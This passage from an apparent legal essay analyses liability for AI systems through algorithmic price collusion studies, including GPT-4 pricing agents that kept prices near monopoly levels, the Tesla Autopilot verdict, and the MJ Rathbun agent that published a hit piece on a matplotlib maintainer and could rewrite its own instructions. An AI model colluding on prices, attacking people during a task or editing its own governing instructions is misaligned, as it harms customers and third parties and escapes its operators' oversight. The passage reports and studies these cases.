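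Other work shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the programs learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning programs lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes research in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Asker and colleagues in which prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. The survey also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning much to set prices.

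Whether retaliation or incomplete learning keeps prices high matters a good deal for control, even though it makes no difference to customers. A developer chooses how much a program explores and how it updates its estimates, so if those choices determine whether prices stay high, the developer can take precautions. Testing is less straightforward, because a program's prices can depend on its opponent. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together, with learning still off, the excess of prices over the competitive level fell by 80%. A firm that tests its program against an unfamiliar opponent might therefore see healthy competition and fail to foresee how the program will price after a year against a regular competitor.

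### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database. Pricing software that learns became widely available to them in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the database to study how the software affected margins. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in several ways within a few weeks, for example by responding faster to rivals. Well-run stations might both buy software and earn more for other reasons, so the researchers relied on differences in how widely each brand's stations had adopted it, which suggested where head office had encouraged its use.

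Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that about 20% of stations appeared to have adopted the software and that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. Assad and colleagues report that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted, and that a station with no local competitor gained nothing. In their 2021 draft, they found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

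This pattern helps with factual causation. If margins rise only when both stations use the software, each station's decision to adopt it is a cause of the whole increase, and neither can claim that the other was the sole cause. The evidence on how the margins rose is weaker, because the researchers inferred adoption from the prices themselves and could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. Two programs that learn separately could produce similar price data to one supplier that prices for both competitors, although the law may treat the two cases very differently. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms involved.

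### Language models as pricing agents

Pricing agents based on large language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit. They didn't mention cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars, and didn't reveal that the competitor was a machine.

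The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases the quantity sold. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to markedly higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily have written either version without thinking about competition law.

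The agents' notes gave a clue to the reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. An agent's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so the researchers tested the link by rewinding the runs and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change.

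*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most such experiments pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other, while real firms use different models, prompts and information. Fish and colleagues tested some of this variation, and their results held when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent, and also with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. At one price a day, 300 periods is ten months, so a firm that uses a language model can no longer rely on the old reassurance that learning would take years.

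### A prohibition on agreements

Competition law mostly forbids competitors to agree on prices. In the United States, a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "meeting of the minds". A seller is normally allowed to look at a rival's public price and decide not to undercut it. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it can be as bad for customers as a cartel. Clark and Ershov write that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative would not break competition statutes in most jurisdictions.

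One reason for this restraint is that authorities find it hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, whereas communication between competitors gives them something definite to look for. Another is that a ban on high prices alone would leave an honest seller guessing what it may charge. According to Calvano and colleagues, the lenient approach also rests partly on a belief that people rarely manage to collude without talking. Their programs regularly did so and left "no trace whatever of concerted action". The two programmers may never have heard of each other, so the search for a meeting of minds fails here, much as the search for the programmer's knowledge would have failed in *Quoine* if the program had learned what price to set.

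Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its industry, which they could not do with a sales manager. Clark and Ershov propose testing programs before firms use them and flagging any that retaliate against price cuts. The later findings complicate both ideas, because a regulator would need to test competing programs together, and a search for retaliation could miss programs that keep prices high only because they stopped experimenting too soon.

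### RealPage and the shared adviser

American enforcement has focused on cases where competitors use the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. In 2022 and 2023, renters sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

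The US Justice Department brought its own civil case. Daniel Glad, who leads its criminal antitrust enforcement, described the outcome in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Under a judgment that RealPage accepted in November 2025, its software may use only rental data at least twelve months old, and RealPage may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. The government's case against the landlords continued, and some of them have since settled. LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

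Glad compares these arrangements to a wheel, with the software company as the hub, its contracts with customers as the spokes, and an understanding among the customers as the rim. If the customers have such an understanding, the arrangement may be illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns it without studying the market. Otherwise, the court weighs the good and bad effects of the separate contracts. In December 2024 a Seattle court let a claim of per se price-fixing proceed against Yardi, another maker of rental software. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotels, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

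The Justice Department takes a broad view of what can count as a rim. In a March 2025 filing quoted in Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, it argued that competitors' joint use of a common pricing algorithm can be illegal per se even if they don't always use it the same way. Glad would go as far as criminal charges where competitors knew that their confidential data would shape one another's prices. No court has yet ruled on how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, and the department considered criminal charges in the housing case before choosing civil ones, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*.

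These measures would have little effect on the programs that Calvano and colleagues studied. The restrictions on RealPage cover confidential data passed through a shared supplier, whereas two independent programs can learn to keep prices high using only public prices. Rules about pricing itself might work better, but they can backfire. Since 1 April 2026, in response to an energy crisis, Germany has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, and to cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) found that average petrol margins then rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins did not change significantly.

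### What a firm could know, and when

The hospital in *Roe* escaped liability because the danger was then unknown, but a hospital that stored its ampoules the same way after the case became known would have had no such excuse. The risk that pricing programs will learn to keep prices high also became known, though over several years. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak reported that Q-learning programs restricted output and so raised prices. By 2018 American regulators had held hearings on algorithmic collusion, and the Canadian and British competition authorities had published papers about it. The 2020 experiment showed how easily such collusion could arise, the German study found signs of it in a real market, and Fish and colleagues produced it with a commercial language model and a few lines of ordinary English.

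A firm that installed a learning program in 2005 could fairly have said that it had no reason to expect this, but a large retailer that installs one in December 2026 could not. The retailer can foresee that customers may end up paying more than they would under competition, even though it cannot predict which prices its program will try, when the program will stop undercutting, or where prices will settle. This description of the harm is specific enough to suggest precautions. The retailer can simulate its program against likely competitors, change how much the program explores, rewrite its instructions, or cap its margin.

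The risk becomes foreseeable to the software's developer first, because it has specialists who should follow the research. The owner of a single petrol station is unlikely to read economics journals, and a court would ask what a reasonable station owner would know. The risk becomes foreseeable to such customers when the developer warns them or the press reports it. A developer whose program works quite differently from Q-learning could cite the critical studies to argue that the 2020 results were little guide to how its own program would behave, though the experiments with language models have weakened that argument.

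The firm that could prevent the harm also profits from it, so unlike the owner of the *Anna C* it has no loss of its own to avoid. Any pressure to take precautions has to come from the law. But liability under competition law depends on whether there was an agreement, not on whether the firm could have foreseen the price, and a customer who sued in negligence would probably run into the restrictions on recovering purely economic loss. This gap in liability has a different cause from the one Matthias described, because people at both firms may have had enough knowledge and control to prevent the harm and still not be liable.

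Published research could matter more where competitors have some contact. Glad holds that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. Suppose a sales director has read that two learning programs can keep prices high, and she tells a competitor which program she is about to install and suggests it do the same. If the competitor agrees, prosecutors would have the meeting of minds they need, and her reading would help show what the two meant to achieve.

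## Benavides v Tesla: control shared between a driver and a machine

The pricing programs in those studies ran without supervision, whereas a driver-assistance system does much of the driving while a person watches, ready to take over. That arrangement failed in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, when a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog (2025) reported. Earlier Autopilot trials had not involved a victim outside the car, according to the same blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025). Benavides and Angulo had been standing beside the road and had never agreed to rely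 on the system.

### Eleven seconds on Card Sound Road

Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided what could go to trial. George McGee had owned the car for three months and had bought it partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. Its Autopilot used cruise control to keep a safe distance from the car in front and steered to keep the car in its lane. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of driving automation, so the driver had to watch the road throughout and remained responsible for the car.

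Card Sound Road has two lanes and little lighting, and people often stop beside it. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Benavides and Angulo.

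McGee accepted that, if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at 62 miles an hour. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, which left about 150 feet at that speed. Even an attentive driver would cover most of that distance before his foot reached the brake.

Autopilot did not learn from McGee as he drove, although Tesla used data from its customers' cars to improve the software. McGee, however, learned to get around Autopilot's lockout. When drivers ignored repeated warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot locked them out for the rest of the drive, which the court papers call a strikeout. McGee found that he could restore access by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, many less than ten minutes apart. On the day of the crash he had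 already had one and was one chime away from another. The car recorded his misuse, but Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

Herbosch's point about performance logs applies here too, because Tesla held the evidence of what its car had detected. Tesla told the plaintiffs that crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

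### The duty to watch and the ability to step in

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had been in control. For at least the last 20 seconds, his foot had been on the accelerator and the car had detected his hands on the wheel. He had braked for the same stop sign dozens of times. He had testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job.

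But McGee had also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Bloom thought a juror might compare McGee to a ship's captain, who is responsible for the voyage but expects his first mate to step in competently. The two parts of his testimony are consistent, because a person can know he is responsible for a machine and still believe it will catch his mistakes.

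McGee had formal control, meaning the duty to supervise the car. Practical control, the ability to intervene in time, also requires attention, and when a system drives well, the supervisor has little to do and few reminders that he is needed. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, acknowledged that people can become complacent when they think an automated system is highly reliable. The same could happen to an office worker who has to approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day and has never seen a bad one.

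Tesla exercised its practical control earlier, when it decided which roads Autopilot would work on, how closely the car checked the driver's attention, and how easily he could escape a lockout. The parties agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. It was less clear who was better placed over the previous three months, since Tesla could have made lockouts harder to escape for every customer at once.

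### Foreseeable misuse

The plaintiffs took two strict-liability claims to the jury, design defect and failure to warn. Foreseeability still mattered, because both of Florida's tests for defective design refer to it. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the other, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

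A manufacturer may therefore have to guard against foreseeable misuse, here a driver's over-reliance on Autopilot. The plaintiffs had some good evidence from before the crash. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond. Its manual warned against using the steering feature except on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, told the jury that Tesla had been having trouble with drivers ignoring its warnings.

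Other evidence is weaker on this point. The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, also found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, but it reached that conclusion about five years after the crash. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Even that small share would amount to a large number of cars.

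The plaintiffs said the car should have had a geofence (software that blocks a feature outside approved roads), closer monitoring of the driver, and braking or a warning for the obstacles it had detected. Tesla answered that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one had a geofence. That was a Cadillac, which, unlike the Tesla, was built for hands-free driving. Only four cars used cameras to watch the driver. Tesla also said that no car in the world could have prevented this crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused other accidents by making cars stop unnecessarily. Florida juries must consider the state of the art at the time the product was made, a rule that protects manufacturers much as Lord Denning's warning about hindsight protected the hospital in *Roe*.

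Factual causation was fairly easy to show on the braking theory, because working brakes would have helped whatever McGee was doing, but this was also the theory on which Tesla had its best evidence about the state of the art. A geofence or a stricter lockout was plainly feasible, but it could have prevented the crash only by changing McGee's behaviour. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that drivers without Autopilot also reach for their phones and that some run the same stop sign. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Still, a driver who has to steer for himself at that speed has a strong reason not to bend down for long. Bloom let the jury decide, since the plaintiffs needed to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries.

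Tesla also argued that McGee's recklessness was the sole legal cause. Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes and that a defect need not be the main one. The plaintiffs argued that a driver's carelessness would relieve Tesla of liability only if it was highly unusual or bizarre. If drivers predictably stop paying attention when the car steers itself, their inattention is one of the risks that make a poor design dangerous, which makes it hard to treat as an intervening act.

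How broadly the danger was described mattered most in the claim about warnings. A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla said everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought this described the danger too broadly. She asked whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and found that reasonable people could disagree. The name "Autopilot" suggested that the car could do more than it could, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said publicly that cars using it were already safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's statements, but that did not matter here because the test was what a reasonable person would have found obvious.

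Tesla's broader objection is that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may protect many people but encourage a few to drive recklessly. If carmakers have to pay for the crashes those few cause, they may leave the feature out. This is a serious argument against making carmakers pay for every crash, but a weaker one against a duty to add cheap safeguards, since a stricter lockout would mainly affect drivers who keep ignoring warnings. However, Tesla could fairly reply that nobody had shown that a geofence would make driving safer overall.

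### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides's family at $59 million, a total of $129 million. Florida uses comparative fault, under which each party generally pays only its own percentage. Tesla's 33% came to $42.57 million, and the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's 67%, about $86.4 million, from Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million against Tesla alone in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Some reports, including Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, give $329 million, which is the full compensation, including McGee's share, plus the punitive damages.

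The figures agree with those in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), which reports Tesla's share as $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and a case page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, as did several business groups. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers can misuse it.

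More than four-fifths of the damages are punitive, and Tesla's state of mind matters again for that part. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, points out that a jury can find a product defective without finding anyone at fault. It argues that a company that followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings cannot have been that culpable. In 2025 a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v Banner*, which the foundation considers materially similar. The plaintiffs' best answer is evidence of what Tesla knew, including the NTSB's recommendations and its own records of drivers ignoring warnings.

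Even if some punitive damages survive, the appeal court may reduce them. The three states want a limit of three times Tesla's share of the compensation, and the foundation argues that the US Constitution allows no more than an equal amount.

| Possible outcome, $ million | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
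| Equal to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Tesla wins on liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Of these outcomes, only the last two would be better for Tesla than that settlement. It could also win a new trial, or persuade the court to cut the compensation itself.

### The person in the seat under British law

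The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with shared control by setting out in advance when a person has to watch the road. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A regulator may authorise a vehicle that can do this safely and legally, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then takes responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". She generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, but she still has other duties, such as insuring it.

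The car may prompt her to take over, but it must give her enough time to prepare, which an alert 1.65 seconds before a crash could hardly do. She loses her immunity if she fails to take control by the end of that period. An earlier Act of 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victims of a crash that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

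This immunity would not have protected McGee. Autopilot required him to keep watching, so the car would not have qualified and he would have remained an ordinary driver. The Act does address one source of over-reliance by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Even then, most cars with driver assistance will fall outside it, and their drivers will have the same duty to watch that McGee had.

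### How people divide the blame

A jury needs a good deal of common sense to divide responsibility, and psychologists can test how people do this when an AI system is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which someone lost money because an AI system, or in one experiment a person, hacked bank accounts. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution.

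In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. In the story, the system chose hacking on its own. The participants rated the system at 80 for causation and the user at 42. The second experiment, with 159 participants, varied how much the user had decided.

| What the user told the AI system | Causation: user | Causation: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
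| To make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| To make money, with no method given | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither; the AI chose goal and method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants shifted responsibility to the system when it chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The third experiment recruited 160 people and reversed the roles. When an AI system told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person above 90 for causation and the system below 30. They judged people more harshly than machines for the same choice.

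The fourth experiment, again with 160 recruits, added the developer. In one version, the user ordered the hacking and the developer had released the system despite tests showing that it could attack banks. Participants rated the user at 86 for causation, the developer at 78 and the system at 54, and they thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. In the other version, the user asked only for money and left the system unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer at about 82 for causation and the system at 73, a difference that was not statistically significant. They judged the developer much the same whether it had ignored the test results or never run the tests. This is close to the legal position that reasonable care can include finding out about a risk.

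Introducing the developer lowered the ratings of the user but barely changed those of the AI system. The fifth experiment, also with 160 recruits, divided the system into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causation score was 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment. It might therefore help a lawyer defending a user to describe the system's parts separately.

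The Miami jury blamed the user more than these results might suggest, but McGee was speeding and looking for his phone, whereas the user who asked only for money had done little wrong. The jurors also had to divide 100% of the responsibility between McGee and Tesla, with none for Autopilot, while participants in the experiments could give every party a high score. The experiments do not show whether jurors who blame a machine would transfer that blame to its developer or to its user. The participants also did not hear witnesses, receive a judge's instructions or argue with one another.

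The results suggest that most people do not see a responsibility gap. Participants readily blamed developers who were far removed from the harm, even when the system itself had chosen the harmful method. They also put a lot of blame on the AI system, which cannot pay compensation. Matthias was asking whether blaming developers is fair, so these results do not refute him.

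## The MJ Rathbun agent: a published attack that its operator says nobody ordered

On 11 February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had just rejected code the agent had submitted. McGee was in the car when it crashed, but the person who ran this agent says no human asked for the article or read it before it was published.

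### A rejected contribution

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four blog posts, Shambaugh explains that he rejected the code mainly because it came from an AI agent. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new contribution, to limit the load on its volunteers. The project had also set this task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

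The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model use tools and work on a schedule without waiting for a prompt. It had its own blog and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After the rejection, it went through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness, as reported in The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. It then shared the link on GitHub. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a direct link to its blog.

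Shambaugh calls the article defamatory. American courts often treat a charge of hypocrisy as opinion, so a defamation claim would have to rest on false statements of fact. Shambaugh says the agent's posts contained obvious ones. A private person would also have to show that whoever was responsible for publishing them was at least negligent.

With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub. It had worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours after it started. It posted an apology during the same stretch but left the article online.

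### What the operator set up

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, they called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, respond to comments, and blog often about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. They ran it on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, a sensible precaution that protected only the operator's personal data.

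The operator supervised the agent through messages five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not order the attack or review the article, and that when the agent reported complaints about it, they replied only that it should "act more professional". One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The line comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but a claimant's lawyer would ask about it.

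The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a file of plain-English instructions on how to behave that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file did not mention attacking anyone, and Shambaugh found in it none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training.

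Both the operator and the agent could edit this file. It ended with an invitation for the agent to update it, in wording taken from OpenClaw's default version. Another line required the agent to tell the user about any change.

### How likely it was that a human ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

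The speed of the work supports the first account, because the agent researched and published two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The posts also read like machine-written prose, whereas the operator's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. But nobody can verify the operator's story. The public record covers only the agent's activity on GitHub, and the operator could have sent it instructions at any time during the 59 hours. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story starting to spread. This suggests a possible motive, although Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created it.

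Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear whether the operator made its instructions so combative or the agent did, by editing its own file. Shambaugh does not divide the 75% between these versions and thinks the truth is somewhere in between. The operator says they do not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The free-speech line is some evidence against self-editing, because it refers to the "1st ammendment", a misspelling that looks human.

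Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the public whether a human was behind the article, because attacks like this are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. It would matter much more in a civil case, where a claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Shambaugh puts the chance that a human ordered, approved or wrote the article at only 25%, so a claimant with no better evidence would have to argue that the operator was liable for an article they had not ordered.

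### What the operator controlled

The operator launched the agent, wrote at least some of its instructions, gave it permission to publish, and could have switched it off at any time, but did not choose the words of the attack. For negligence, the permission to publish probably matters most, because the operator could have had the agent save its posts as drafts for the operator to read before publication.

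Whether a reasonable person would have done so depends on what they could have foreseen. The operator could argue, like the hospital in *Roe*, that nobody knew of the danger, since Shambaugh calls the attack the first of its kind and says OpenClaw had made it possible only within the previous two weeks. But anyone who tells an agent to hold strong opinions and blog about its dealings with strangers can foresee that it may publish something false about one of them. The obvious precaution is to read the posts before they are published.

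Factual causation depends on what would have happened if the operator had taken reasonable care, and a careful reader would probably have stopped the article. It would therefore not help the operator to argue that, given how little attention they paid to the agent's other messages, a review would have changed nothing. The operator's position is worse after publication, because they knew about the complaints and still kept the agent running for six days. Leaving the agent on may have done little additional harm, since Shambaugh knows of no further attacks, but leaving the article online did add to the harm.

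*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that agents of this sort pose a deeper problem for the law. Courts can usually rely on either the user's control over a system's output or the maker's ability to foresee how people will use it and what may go wrong. For example, someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot can read the draft, and the maker of a diagnostic tool knows what the tool is for. An agent whose behaviour is partly random, develops with use and adapts to new settings weakens both control and foresight, because the user no longer chooses the steps and the maker no longer knows the purpose.

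The Rathbun case fits this description fairly well. The operator saw nothing in advance and switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. But Mukherjee and Chang are concerned with control over the output, which the operator had chosen to give up and could have taken back with a single instruction. The remedy they propose, strict or no-fault liability for enterprises and particular sectors, would suit a bank or a hospital better than an anonymous hobbyist.

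### A tool left running

If the agent was a tool, its user is liable, as someone who types a libel on a word processor is. The analogy works well if the operator ordered the article. If they did not, it still has some use, since people can also misuse a tool by leaving it unattended. A man who leaves a garden sprinkler on and floods his neighbour's cellar is liable for leaving it on, even though he never aimed it at the cellar. But a claimant who argues this has to prove that the operator was careless, so the analogy adds little to ordinary negligence.

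Because the agent could edit its own settings, the operator could also argue that the agent that attacked Shambaugh was no longer the one they had launched. But the operator had left in place a standing invitation to make such edits, and could have locked the settings file or compared it with the original.

### An employee on a frolic

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) proposes extending this rule to machines. A court would first judge the machine's outward behaviour as it would a person's. A self-driving car that missed a stop sign, for example, would be negligent if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign. The deployer would then be liable if the harm fell within the characteristic risks of the machine's task.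 The claimant would not have to show that the deployer foresaw the act or did anything wrong.

Traditionally, an employer is not liable for a "frolic", in which a worker abandons the job for purposes of his own, but is liable for a mere "detour". Courts have interpreted that liability broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock. The court held the government liable because drunken seamen crossing the dock were a normal hazard of running ships. In *Bazley v. Curry*, the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's home liable for an employee's sexual abuse of the children, although the abuse was directly opposed to the home's purposes. Huberman's possible example of harm outside a machine's task is a car that starts its engine in a garage to recharge its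 battery and kills someone with carbon monoxide.

By this standard, the attack on Shambaugh looks like part of the agent's job. The operator had told the agent to submit code, respond to comments and blog about its work, and the attack was a blog post about Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. The rule against being an "asshole" would not protect the operator from liability, because an employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden if the conduct is an improper way of doing authorised work.

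Mukherjee and Chang object that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be an employee or a legal agent. Huberman accepts that his theory uses a fiction, but says the fiction serves only to settle what humans owe one another. A larger gap is that he does not decide whether the responsible deployer is the user or the distributor. In this case the operator seems the better candidate, because the agent was pursuing the operator's project. Huberman also had physical machines in mind, such as cars and surgical robots, and courts have far more experience judging what a reasonable driver would do than what a reasonable blogging agent would do.

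The agent itself posted a different objection on GitHub, that a boss can retrain or dismiss a worker while an operator can only add a note to the prompt. Shambaugh advises against relying much on the comment, and it is factually wrong, because an operator can revoke an agent's accounts or delete it, which is more power than any employer has over an employee.

Self-editing weakens this analogy least, because Huberman's test depends on the assigned task, not on the worker's temperament. If an agent rewrote the task itself, a court would have to hold the operator to the original assignment. Otherwise, the agent's edits could release the operator from liability.

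### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) also uses the idea of a frolic, but to nearly the opposite effect. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together, and classifies each step an agent takes by how it relates to the human's plan.

| Kind of interaction | Example | Legal model | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the human controls each step | A search query | Ordinary product liability | The maker, if the tool is defective |
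| Collaborative planning: the human sets the goal, the agent picks the means | An agent asked to arrange a speaking slot at Davos agrees to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs | Independent contractor | Whoever failed to limit the agent's powers |
| Collaborative planning: the agent advises, the human acts | Lawyers file court cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional negligence and misrepresentation | The adviser's maker or the professional, depending on the warnings |
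| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | A companion chatbot slides into encouraging self-harm | An employee's frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

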